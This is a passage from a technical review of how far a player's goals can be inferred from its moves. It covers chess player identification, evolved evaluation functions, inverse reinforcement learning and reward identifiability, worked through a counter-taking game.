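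To identify who played a set of games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 copies on the games and picked the copy that predicted the most moves correctly. A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Games available | All moves | Without each side's first 5 moves | Without each side's first 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 95% | 55% |

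Small differences in accuracy are enough because they add up over many moves. Suppose there are n players, and each copy predicts a stranger's move correctly with probability p and its own player's with probability p(1 + ε). If the moves are independent, McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the right copy will come first with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of moves exceeds

(24/ε²) · (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

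For 400 players, with p = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 19,900 moves. This is conservative, since 100 games were usually enough and contain far fewer moves.

Mistakes were the most revealing moves. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only moves that lowered the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10%, the success rate rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. That is only two or three more players out of 400, but the test used only about a third of the moves. The size of the mistakes was of little use by itself. A simpler classifier that saw only how much each move had hurt the player's position was right at most 1.4% of the time. Players can be identified by which mistakes they make, because a position usually offers more ways to play badly than to play well.

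Training a separate model for each player takes thousands of games. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a method that needs far fewer in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*. They trained one network to turn any game into a list of 512 numbers, so that games by the same person produce similar lists. To identify someone, they averaged the lists from 100 of that person's games and looked for the closest average among the known players.

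This method picked the right person out of 2,844 players 86% of the time, using only the moves from move 15 onwards. With the openings included, its accuracy rose to 98%, but players repeat their own openings so often that a crude method using only the first five moves scored 93%. Differences in skill don't explain the result, because the method did even better, at 92.6%, when all the candidates had ratings close to 1900.

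The strongest players are harder to tell apart. The same network identified only 31% of high-ranked players from 2,157 candidates. One reason may be that it had learned from amateurs. Another is that the best players make fewer mistakes and choose from a smaller set of good moves.

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small language model on the games of each of ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Nine of the ten models predicted their own grandmaster's moves more accurately than the other models did on average, but only by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, and the tenth did slightly worse than the others. The probabilities that the models gave to the moves were more informative than their single best guesses. Nine of the ten models gave the highest probability to their own grandmaster's games. This advantage was largest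 in the opening but lasted into the endgame, so memorised openings don't account for all of it. Frisoni and colleagues nevertheless say that the styles of elite players largely overlap.

### Do matching moves mean matching goals?

Chess engines all try to win, but their match rates (how often two engines choose the same move) range from about 35% for independent engines to 98% for an engine compared with itself. Since every pair shares the same goal, the match rate mainly measures how similar the engines' evaluation functions are, not whether their goals match.

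In the counter game, the match rate between two programs can be a misleading guide to whether they share an objective. Suppose a tester compares programs on every pile of three or more counters. Two plain winners differ only in whether they compare moves with ">" or "≥". The first always takes 1 and the second always takes 3, so they agree in 0% of positions even though they have the same objective. If the second program's objective is changed from winning to losing, all its moves are still tied and it still takes 3, so it matches the original second winner in 100% of positions. A collector that takes the larger number whenever its moves are tied also matches that winner in 100%.

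A chess engine whose objective is to lose is an extreme case, because it would soon play very differently from one whose objective is to win. A smaller change of objective would be easier to miss. For example, Leela Chess Zero's contempt setting changes how strongly the program avoids draws but does not change its network, so most of its fingerprint would probably remain.

A close match can still help reveal the goal indirectly. If an unknown program agrees with a known engine almost as often as the engine agrees with itself, it is probably the same engine or a close copy. An observer can then find out what the original's programmers designed it to do. This relies on the original's history, so it fails if someone has since given the copy a new objective.

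Different fingerprints are also poor evidence of different goals. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White by whether the player opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the fingerprints from the two halves of one player's games were as far apart as those of different players, though the player probably had the same objective in both.

Some people's patterns of move choices may partly reflect their goals, since one person may want an exciting game and another may mostly want to avoid losing. But identifying a player from these patterns doesn't show which parts come from goals and which come from habit, knowledge or skill.

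### From moves to an evaluation function

Another approach is to work out what a player values in a position. David, Koppel and Netanyahu (2008) did this for Falcon, a strong chess program, in *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization*. Falcon's evaluation function had more than 100 parameters, such as the value of a rook or the penalty for an isolated pawn. They tried to imitate this function with a weaker program, Maestro, which had fewer than 40 parameters.

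The algorithm began with 1,000 random sets of values for Maestro's parameters. Maestro scored a sample of positions using each set, and the algorithm measured how far those scores were from Falcon's on average. Sets with smaller errors were more likely to contribute to the next generation, which the algorithm made by combining sets and adding occasional random changes. After 300 generations, which took less than eight minutes, the best set gave scores within 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) of Falcon's on average in new positions.

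The original Maestro lost a 300-game match to Falcon by 101 points to 199, while the new version lost by only 148.5 to 151.5. David and colleagues thus reproduced Falcon's strength using an evaluation function with fewer than half as many parameters. An observer studying the copy would learn roughly how Falcon scores positions but not which parameters it uses.

Usually an observer sees only moves, which contain less information than scores. David, van den Herik and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs*, took one position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games and used half of them for training. The algorithm's only feedback on each position was whether the program's move matched the grandmaster's. As in SIMEX, the program looked only one move ahead. The best set of values from the first run matched 32.4% of the grandmasters' moves in training and 30.4%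 in the positions held back for testing.

David and colleagues repeated the process ten times from different random starting values and got ten different sets of parameters. The resulting programs were similar in strength but had different playing styles. The overall scale of the values also couldn't be determined from moves, because doubling every value leaves the program's choices unchanged, so David and colleagues set the value of a pawn at 100.

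On average, the ten runs gave a knight a value of 521 and a queen 1,710. Chess players usually count a knight as three pawns and a queen as nine, so the programs valued pawns at little more than half the usual amount relative to the other pieces. David and colleagues suggest that the programs had learned from the grandmasters' willingness to sacrifice pawns. The short search might also explain the low value. A program that looks one move ahead doesn't account for the opponent's recapture, so a low value for pawns may have stopped it from taking defended ones.

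Under either explanation, the low value is part of an estimate of who is winning. It doesn't mean that grandmasters have some goal besides winning that makes them willing to lose pawns.

The 2008 paper also proposed identifying players by evolving a program for each player and checking which program best matched a new game. McIlroy-Young and colleagues later succeeded with a similar procedure that used neural networks. In the later work, David and colleagues trained on the games of single grandmasters and found that a one-move search could capture only a general grandmaster style.

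### Recovering rewards from simulated battles

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021), Rucker, Adams and colleagues tried to recover reward functions in a combat game. They simulated 36 battles between a red force and a blue force on open ground. Red always attacked directly. Blue attacked directly in 12 battles, tried to go around the enemy's side in 13 and fell back in 11. The researchers treat winning as the goal of both sides and use the reward function to describe the strategy.

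Their algorithm began with a random reward function and calculated how a soldier should move to collect the most reward. It then compared the situations this soldier would encounter with those in the recording, adjusted the reward function to reduce the difference, and repeated these steps. To keep the calculation manageable, all the other soldiers followed their recorded paths whatever the simulated soldier did.

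A classifier given the recovered reward functions identified Blue's strategy in 26 of 36 battles (72%), compared with 22 (61%) for a classifier given only a summary of Blue's behaviour. This four-battle difference is weak evidence that reward functions work better.

In principle, a reward function should be more useful than a record of behaviour because it can predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. But these reward functions seem to partly reflect the circumstances of the battles they were inferred from. When Rucker and colleagues grouped the functions by similarity, one group contained all seven battles in which the two sides had started very close together, even though Blue had used all three strategies in those battles. The researchers note that many soldiers died early in close battles, before the strategies had time to develop.

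The method also couldn't have discovered that Blue wanted to win. The reward function it inferred could depend only on a soldier's distances from the nearest and farthest living soldiers on each side and on two measures of the angles between the forces. If one force retreated to save its soldiers and another made the same movements to lure the enemy into a trap, the algorithm would give them the same reward.

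## How many goals fit perfect play in one fixed environment?

Rucker and colleagues' program for simulated battles searched for one reward function that reproduced a soldier's movements. Infinitely many others would have worked as well, if only because doubling every reward doesn't change which movements earn the most. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of candidates in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming the observer knows the environment and the player's complete policy. Their result is for a single agent, so it applies to a game only if the opponent follows a fixed rule and the observer can therefore treat the opponent as part of the environment.

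### Ng and Russell's theorem

We can check whether a policy is optimal by comparing, in each state, following the policy with making a different move once and following the policy from then on. If no different move is better in any state, the policy is optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a formula. R is a list of the rewards for arriving at each state. The table P_a gives the probability of going from any state to any other when the player makes move a, and P_π does the same for the moves that the policy π picks. Then π is optimal if and only if, for every move a and in every state,

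(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is short for the sum R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, where I is the identity matrix. It lists the value of each state to a player who follows the policy from there.
- Multiplying this list by P_a gives the average value of the state that move a leads to. Multiplying it by P_π gives the same for the policy's own move.
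- The difference between the two must not be negative.

The observer knows everything in the formula except R. Each inequality constrains a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with known weights, so the reward functions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. With d states and k moves in each, there are (k − 1)d inequalities, and the reward functions that satisfy all of them form the *consistent reward set*. If the observer also assumes a highest and a lowest possible reward, this set is a polytope, a flat-faced solid in d dimensions.

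No record of moves can rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, because it gives every plan a value of zero, which makes every plan optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such explanations "just silly".

On a face of the set, one of the inequalities becomes an equality, so some other move is exactly as good as the policy's. Away from the faces, the policy's move is strictly better than every alternative. Rewards picked at random would almost never land on a face. But games usually reward only the result, so all the winning moves in a position are tied.

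Because the boundaries are flat, any mixture of two reward functions that fit a player's moves also fits those moves. For example, if the moves fit both liking counters and wanting to lose, they also fit every mixture of the two.

### What a player who always takes 3 could want

The counter game, in which players take turns removing 1 or 3 counters, shows how many goals can fit perfect play. Suppose the opponent always takes 1, and the player takes 3 whenever at least 3 remain. The player's reward is *a* for winning, plus *c* for each counter it takes, minus *b* for each move it makes. Any of these values can be negative. Rewards are not discounted, which works because the game always ends.

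Start from an odd pile of n counters, so that the player makes the last move. The opponent removes one counter after each of the player's moves except the last. If the player takes k counters in m moves, then k + m − 1 = n, and the player's total reward is

a + ck − bm = a − b(n + 1) + (b + c)k.

Only the last term depends on how the player plays. If b + c is positive, the player should take as many counters as possible by always taking 3. If b + c is negative, it should always take 1. If b + c is zero, every way of playing is equally good. From an even pile the player always loses, and the same reasoning gives a total of (b + c)k − bn, so the best play still depends only on the sign of b + c.

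Always taking 3 is therefore optimal exactly when b + c ≥ 0. The consistent reward set is half of the space of possible values for a, b and c, bounded by the plane b + c = 0.

| What the player wants | a | b | c | Is always taking 3 optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to win | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but so is any other play |
| Only to lose | −1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but so is any other play |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but so is any other play |
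| As many counters as possible | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| To lose, and to make few moves | −5 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| To win without taking counters, but above all to make few moves | 1 | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| To win after a long game | 1 | −1 | 0 | No |

The value of winning, a, can be anything, because the starting pile already determines who wins. An observer therefore cannot tell from the moves whether the player wants to win or to lose, however many games they watch.

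The observer can't tell b from c either. Against this opponent, each extra counter the player takes saves it a move, so a player that wants counters plays the same way as one that wants a short game. The two goals require different moves against the opponent in the first section, which resisted each goal as well as it could. There, from a pile of 6, the quick winner had to take 1 and the collector had to take 3.

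Some piles provide no evidence. From a pile of 5, the player takes four counters in two moves whether it takes 3 and then 1, or 1 and then 3. These options are tied for all values of a, b and c, so the tie doesn't correspond to a face. From a pile of 7, taking 1 instead of 3 lowers the player's total reward by b + c, so a tie there would put the reward on the face where b + c = 0. A perfect player who takes 3 from a pile of 3 but 1 from a pile of 7 must therefore have b + c = 0. These moves narrow down the possible rewards more than always taking 3 would, even though they look less consistent.

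### Differences that never matter and differences the game hides

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that this happens exactly when multiplying one function by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent, and choosing between them is like choosing between dollars and cents. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. They also apply the term to the constant reward function, since no number of experiments can exclude it.

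Amin and Singh call the rest *experimental* unidentifiability, which occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the observed one. In their example, an agent always takes a shortest route through a maze to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Or perhaps a second square, y, is slightly rewarding too. Then y is a second-ranked goal that decides between tied routes, and the agent passes through y when one of the shortest routes to x does. Other mazes can reveal the difference, for example one in which x is 11 steps away and y is only 4. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove all the experimental ambiguity.

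In the counter game, doubling a, b and c is a representational change. The value of a is experimentally ambiguous, because the player's moves would soon reveal its sign in a game where they affected the result.

Adding a constant bonus for each move can change the best moves in a game that ends, because the player can collect more of the bonus by making the game last longer. In Amin and Singh's model, the agent collects rewards forever, so it receives the bonus whatever it does. In the game that ends, a bonus of 1 for each move lowers b by 1. A player who had b + c = 0.5 would then have b + c = −0.5, and would switch from always taking 3 to always taking 1.

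### Reward shaping

Another harmless change comes from the practice of reward shaping, in which programmers give a learning program extra rewards along the way so that it doesn't have to wait until the end to find out how it did. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The programmer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), which can be any number for each state s, and adds the change in potential to the reward for going from s to s′:

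new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the rewards are summed over a game, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever the game can end, only −Φ of the starting state remains. The player's choices don't affect that term, so it doesn't change how policies compare.

For the counter game, let the potential be minus the number of counters in the pile. The player then receives a point for every counter that leaves the pile between one of its turns and the next, no matter who takes it. These points always add up to the size of the starting pile. Adding them to the goal of winning therefore leaves the optimal moves exactly the same, even though the player would seem to want to empty piles.

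The potential could also be an evaluation function. Suppose a chess program gains nine points when it captures a queen and loses nine when its opponent captures one, and its total from these captures resets to zero when the game ends. Against any fixed opponent, its best moves are the same as those of a program rewarded only for the result. An observer who found that a reward for capturing queens was consistent with the program's moves could not conclude that the program had a goal besides winning.

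Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number can lead to worse play in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. A chess program with a bonus for each check, for example, might put off mate to give more checks. The shaping formula also contains the discount factor γ, so an addition that is harmless at one value of γ can change the best moves at another.

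Amin and Singh's account of harmless changes to the reward omits shaping because their rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives at. If the reward can also depend on the previous state, many more reward functions are impossible to tell apart by experiment.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use

An observer usually infers a reward function for some purpose, and that purpose may not require knowing the function exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether the data are sufficient. They are if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same answer for the intended use.

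For perfect play, the first sorting is coarse. Let R₁ be the true reward function, and suppose the observer sees every move that is optimal under R₁ in every state. Skalse and colleagues prove that another reward function R₂ fits equally well exactly when there is some function Ψ of the states for which

(expected R₂ for the move) + γ · (expected Ψ of the next state) ≤ Ψ(current state),

with equality for the moves that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. One can therefore construct a rival explanation by giving each state any value one likes, setting the rewards of the optimal moves so that they deliver exactly that value, and making every other move worse by any amount. Perfect play reveals which moves are mistakes but not how bad they are. If the player sometimes errs, and makes costly errors less often than cheap ones, its choices can reveal more.

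The table shows how this affects three uses of an inferred reward function.

| Use | Is a record of perfect play enough? |
|---|---|
| Working out perfect play in the same environment | Yes, if the record includes all the tied moves |
| Ranking imperfect players in the same environment | Usually not |
| Working out perfect play under changed rules | No |

The first answer depends on how the player breaks ties. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a player never makes some of the tied moves, the observer cannot in general work out even the full set of optimal policies. Suppose the player in the counter game wants counters, but the observer infers the plain winner's reward function, which also fits the player's moves. A program built to maximise that reward might take 1 from a pile of 7, since all moves are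 tied for a plain winner, but this is a mistake for someone who wants counters. Copying the player's moves would have been safer than maximising the inferred reward.

A chess player who values a win at 1, a loss at 0 and a draw at some number between them illustrates the second use. Against an opponent whose replies are predictable, the player's best moves are the same whether a draw is worth 0.1 or 0.9. But someone who always draws does worse than someone who wins half the games and loses the rest if a draw is worth 0.1, and better if it is worth 0.9. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment has pairs of reward functions like this, except the smallest, with one state and two moves.

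Changed rules are the most serious problem. Skalse and colleagues let the reward for a move depend on the state it leads to. They prove that if a move has different consequences in a new environment, reward functions that were indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment can give the move any expected reward in the new one. In the counter game, a player who takes 3 from a pile of 7 next faces a pile of 3, as long as the opponent takes 1. If a new opponent takes 3, the player next faces a pile of 1. That never happened in the old games, so they place no limit on the reward for it. This result is a worst case because it assumes nothing about which reward functions are plausible. Someone who expects the reward to depend only on counters and results would have much less to worry about.

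An observer who sees only games, and not the whole policy, can rule out even fewer goals. From a pile of 7, the player who always takes 3 next faces a pile of 3 and wins, so it never faces a pile of 5. If facing a pile of 5 would earn it a bonus e, it will still take 3 from the 7 as long as e is no more than b + c, and the observer will never find out about the bonus. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, the rewards in places the player never goes can have any value that isn't high enough to make the player go there.

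### Good play without the right goal

A program can imitate an expert successfully with the wrong reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. It shows that its algorithms produce a policy that performs as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, though it does not guarantee that they find the true weights.

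Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, tried inferring an expert's objective from games of noughts and crosses. The expert chose at random among the *minimax-optimal* moves, those that secured the best result it could force against a perfect opponent. Its opponent in the recorded games moved completely at random. The researchers gave their methods between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations and averaged the results over 200 runs.

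They tested two methods of their own. One inferred a reward function from features such as the number of lines holding one, two or three of a player's marks, and the other estimated the values of moves directly. Neither had any information about how the opponent played. Against a perfect opponent, the policies from both methods soon matched the expert's results. Against a random opponent, they did better than the expert. A rival method that assumes the expert is optimal only matched the expert, and another, which builds its own features, failed completely.

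Tossou and Dimitrakakis credit the improvement to their assumption that the expert may fall short of its own goal. Ties between moves also help explain why there was room to improve. A minimax player rates two moves equally if both guarantee a draw, even though one may give a careless opponent more chances to lose. The expert ignored this difference, and the learned policies took small risks to exploit it, without losing to a perfect opponent.

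This is evidence that a program can learn enough about an expert's goal to outplay the expert, but weaker evidence that it has identified the goal. The researchers measured how well the policies played, not how closely the inferred rewards matched the true reward of one point for three in a row. They also chose features that describe lines of marks, so the list of things the player might want already contained much of the answer.

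### Choosing one goal from the set

Most methods eventually have to pick a single reward function. Ng and Russell suggested the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from its rivals. Amin and Singh's version scores each reward function by adding up the gap in value between the chosen move and the next best one over all states, then subtracting λ times the total size of the rewards. This penalty favours reward functions that give a reward in only a few states. Linear programming can find the highest-scoring reward function quickly.

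The rule assumes that the player's choices matter a good deal to it, and tied moves violate that assumption. Consider piles of up to 8 in the counter game, again with a player who always takes 3. Taking 3 is better than taking 1 by b + c at piles of 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the moves are tied at 5 and 6. If the penalty applies to a, b and c, the score is

4(b + c) − λ(|a| + |b| + |c|).

Suppose a, b and c must each lie between −1 and 1, and λ is 1. The best score is 6, with b = c = 1 and a = 0, which describes a player who wants counters and a short game but doesn't care about winning. If the player actually only wants to win and takes 3 out of habit, the correct answer scores −1, which is lower than the score of 0 for a player who wants nothing.

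The rule also did badly in Amin and Singh's mazes. On a grid of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Amin and Singh tried the rule in 100 random mazes with a range of penalties, each time giving it the agent's full policy in one maze. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the average error on the worst square was more than 5.

The observer could also prefer the simplest goal, as one of the LessWrong commenters proposed for Connect Four. This gets rid of contrived explanations, such as a player who wants to win without taking counters but above all to make few moves. It works well if whoever built the player gave it a goal that is short to describe, which is a reasonable assumption for a board game. But "take the last counter" and "avoid taking the last counter" are about equally simple, so simplicity gives little reason to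 choose between them.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the usual practice of picking one reward function consistent with the observations and treating it as the true one. They propose considering every consistent reward function and choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The size of that worst outcome measures how uninformative the observations are for the purpose at hand.

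Suppose the observer of the counter game has to take over from the player, in the same game and against the same opponent. Always taking 3 is optimal under every consistent reward function, so the worst possible loss is zero. Now suppose the observer has to estimate a, the value of winning, which could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The safest estimate is 0, which could be off by 1. An observer who had never seen the player move would give the same estimate, with the same possible error.

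## Do mistakes and random variation reveal more than perfect play?

Mistakes were the most useful moves for identifying human chess players. They can also show how much better one move is than another, which perfect play cannot. Whether they also reveal a player's goals depends on what the observer knows about how the player makes mistakes.

### What the frequencies add

The usual model of an imperfect player is the *softmax agent*. It chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of the move and λ is a positive number called the *temperature*. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and as the temperature approaches zero it becomes a perfect player. If it makes one move with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, the gap in value between them is

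Q₁ − Q₂ = λ · ln(p₁/p₂).

Suppose the agent makes one move 73% of the time and the other 27%. The ratio is 2.7 and its natural logarithm is about 1, so the first move is worth about one unit of temperature more than the second. If the agent makes each move half the time, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the moves are worth the same.

Suppose the opponent in the counter game always takes 1, and the player again earns *a* for winning and *c* for each counter, and loses *b* for each move. At a pile of 3, taking 3 is better than taking 1 by b + c. A perfect player takes 3 whether b + c is 0.1 or 1. A softmax agent with a temperature of 1 takes 3 about 52.5% of the time when b + c is 0.1 and 73% of the time when it is 1.

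This advantage over perfect play can be arbitrarily large. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe decision problems with one state and two moves in which a perfect player's choice gives no information about which of many reward functions it has, while a softmax agent's choice probabilities identify the right one.

The frequencies give values only relative to the temperature. An agent with b + c = 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1 also takes 3 in 73% of its choices. The frequencies also take many observations to measure. After 100 choices with a true split of 73 to 27, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23 temperatures. Large gaps are even harder to estimate. Choosing the better move 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6 temperatures and choosing it 99.9% of the time implies 6.9, but an observer would need hundreds of choices to distinguish the two.

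Other kinds of imperfection can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated players with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew exactly how each player went wrong. At the right strength, every kind but one made the reward easier to infer than perfect play. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever its reward, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward it had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed, and watching it removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

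### One free number for each state

Even the exact probabilities in every state leave a good deal open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its choices, which makes it a softmax agent. The observer knows the environment, the discount factor, the temperature and the agent's policy. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value v(s) to each state s, and that exactly one reward function will then explain the policy:

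R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent makes move a in state s.

With n states and k moves in each, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The move probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent equations, which leaves n numbers free. Perfect play leaves much more freedom, because the reward functions consistent with it are defined by inequalities instead of equations.

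The freedom arises because it is hard to separate what the agent likes now from what it expects later. Suppose a player facing a pile of 3 takes all 3 counters 73% of the time and 1 otherwise, with λ = 1 and no discounting. If v is zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward of −0.31 for taking 3 and −1.31 for taking 1, so the player prefers taking 3 for its own sake. If v is instead −1 at a pile of 1, both moves earn −0.31, and the player takes 1 less often because it loses a point when it later has to take the last counter.

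### Changing the discount factor

These two explanations predict different play from a less patient player. If γ is 0.5, a player that prefers taking 3 still does so 73% of the time. A player that dislikes taking a single last counter gives that outcome half the weight, so the gap falls to 0.5 and it takes 3 only 62% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. When two agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, an observer who sees both policies will find at most one reward function that fits them, up to a constant. "Sufficiently different" means that no two sets of state values could account for the same rewards in both settings, unless one of the sets is constant.

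The table applies this to goals that a perfect player's moves could not separate in the counter game. It shows how often a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 takes 3 counters. A player who wants to win gains a point for winning, and one who wants to lose loses a point for winning. A player who wants counters gains a point for each one, and one who wants few moves loses a point for every move.

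| What the player wants | Pile of 3, γ = 1 | Pile of 3, γ = 0.5 | Pile of 4, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| To lose | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| Counters | 73% | 82% | 82% |
| Few moves | 73% | 62% | 62% |

Without discounting, a player's choices don't show whether it wants to win or lose. With discounting, a player at a pile of 3 hurries towards a win if it wants one and delays it otherwise. At a pile of 4, it will lose whatever it does, so only the other goals affect its choice.

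Observing play at one discount factor isn't enough to identify the player's objective if the strength of its wishes is also unknown. When γ is 0.5, a player who gets a third of a point per counter takes 3 counters 62% of the time at both piles, and so does the player who wants few moves. Without discounting, the first player takes 3 counters 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the second.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a condition that a computer can easily check. With |S| states and two agents, there are 2|S| unknown values. Each state-move pair supplies an equation, since both agents must get the same reward for it. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. For three agents, the required rank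 is 3|S| − 1.

The condition held in all 100 of Rolland and colleagues' trials with random environments of 18 states and five moves. It also held on a grid of 100 squares, both when the agents' moves went astray at different rates and when only their discount factors differed. In the counter game with piles of up to 8, changing only the discount factor leaves the rank two short of what the condition requires. The player can face piles of 7 and 8 only at the start, so a bonus for starting there wouldn't affect its play and can't be inferred from its choices.

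Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes on its own, like the weather, the reward can never be fully identified, no matter how many agents are observed. They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushed the agent around. Observing more than four agents, each under different winds, revealed nothing more about the reward. But the reward function recovered from four agents still produced the best policy under a new pattern of wind, because the remaining ambiguity didn't affect what the agent should do.

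Two settings can also be too similar to be useful in practice. The player who wants to win takes 3 from a pile of 3 in 52.50% of cases with a discount factor of 0.90, and in 52.25% with 0.91. Detecting that difference would take roughly 300,000 choices at each discount factor.

Observers can rarely adjust a player's patience, and using two players means assuming they want the same thing. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent in an environment that changes over time. Cao and colleagues prove that when there is a known deadline, the way an agent's choices shift as time runs out can determine its reward up to a constant. This requires that the reward for each move stays the same over time, that the observer knows the final reward, and that the agent's moves give it enough control over which states it visits.

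### What if the player is not a softmax agent?

The softmax model does not fit a program that breaks ties by habit. Suppose the plain winner takes 3 whenever it can because its code compares moves with "≥", except for one choice in a hundred, when it slips and takes 1. An observer who treats it as a softmax agent will conclude that it values taking 3 more than taking 1 by 4.6 times the temperature, even though the two moves are tied.

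Adding a second discount factor makes this conclusion look more secure. The program's habit is the same under both factors. Where Cao and colleagues' condition holds, the only reward function that explains these unchanged frequencies is λ ln π(a|s) plus a constant, which rewards following the habit. This function predicts the program's moves correctly but leaves out winning, which the programmer built the program to do.

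Even two versions of the softmax agent can break ties differently. At a pile of 5, a plain winner that makes random errors takes 1 half the time. A plain winner with Cao and colleagues' bonus for variety takes 1 two-thirds of the time, because this leads to a pile of 3, where it has another choice, while taking 3 leads to a pile of 1, where it has none. An observer who mistook the second agent for the first would wrongly conclude that it prefers small moves.

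Skalse and Abate treat these as separate models and work out exactly how far a player can depart from each before the inference fails. They consider it practically impossible to build a fully accurate model of human choice, so an observer needs to know which errors are harmless. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, assuming the wrong temperature only multiplies the candidate reward functions by a positive number, which doesn't change the best moves. Assuming the wrong discount factor is more serious. When γ is 0.5, the player in the table who wants to win takes all 3 counters from a pile of 3 in 62% of cases. An observer who assumed no discounting would infer that the player wants counters or a short game.

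When Chan and colleagues' simulated observer wrongly treated a systematically irrational player as a softmax agent, its conclusions could be worse than its guesses before seeing any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted player on a grid walked to a nearby reward because it didn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. The observer concluded that the distant reward could not be much better. Knowing the kind of irrationality often helped the observer a great deal, even when it had the strength wrong.

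A further problem is that people's impatience doesn't seem to follow a fixed discount factor. Many behavioural scientists think people are better described by *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone considering a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising one step later and 30 for the benefits one step after that. Before the purchase, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the membership seems worth buying. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home seems better.

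The same reward function can therefore lead to three different kinds of behaviour. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership but doesn't exercise. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they wouldn't exercise and never buys the membership. An observer who assumed an ordinary discount factor might conclude that the naive person enjoys owning gym memberships. Only discounting by a constant factor at each step rules out such changes of mind in every situation.

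Even when we know a person's discounting rule, their choices can leave the reward too ambiguous to predict what they would choose under a different rule. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens with softmax choices in almost any environment where episodes end, even with unlimited data, unless both rules give the same relative weight to a reward one step away. For example, we can't work out from an impatient person's choices alone what they would choose if they were patient.

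### When the player's competence is unknown

An observer who tries to infer both a player's goal and how it chooses moves, with no assumptions about the second, cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a player into a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule for turning a reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a perfect Connect Four player might want to lose and have a planner that always picks the worst move for its goal.

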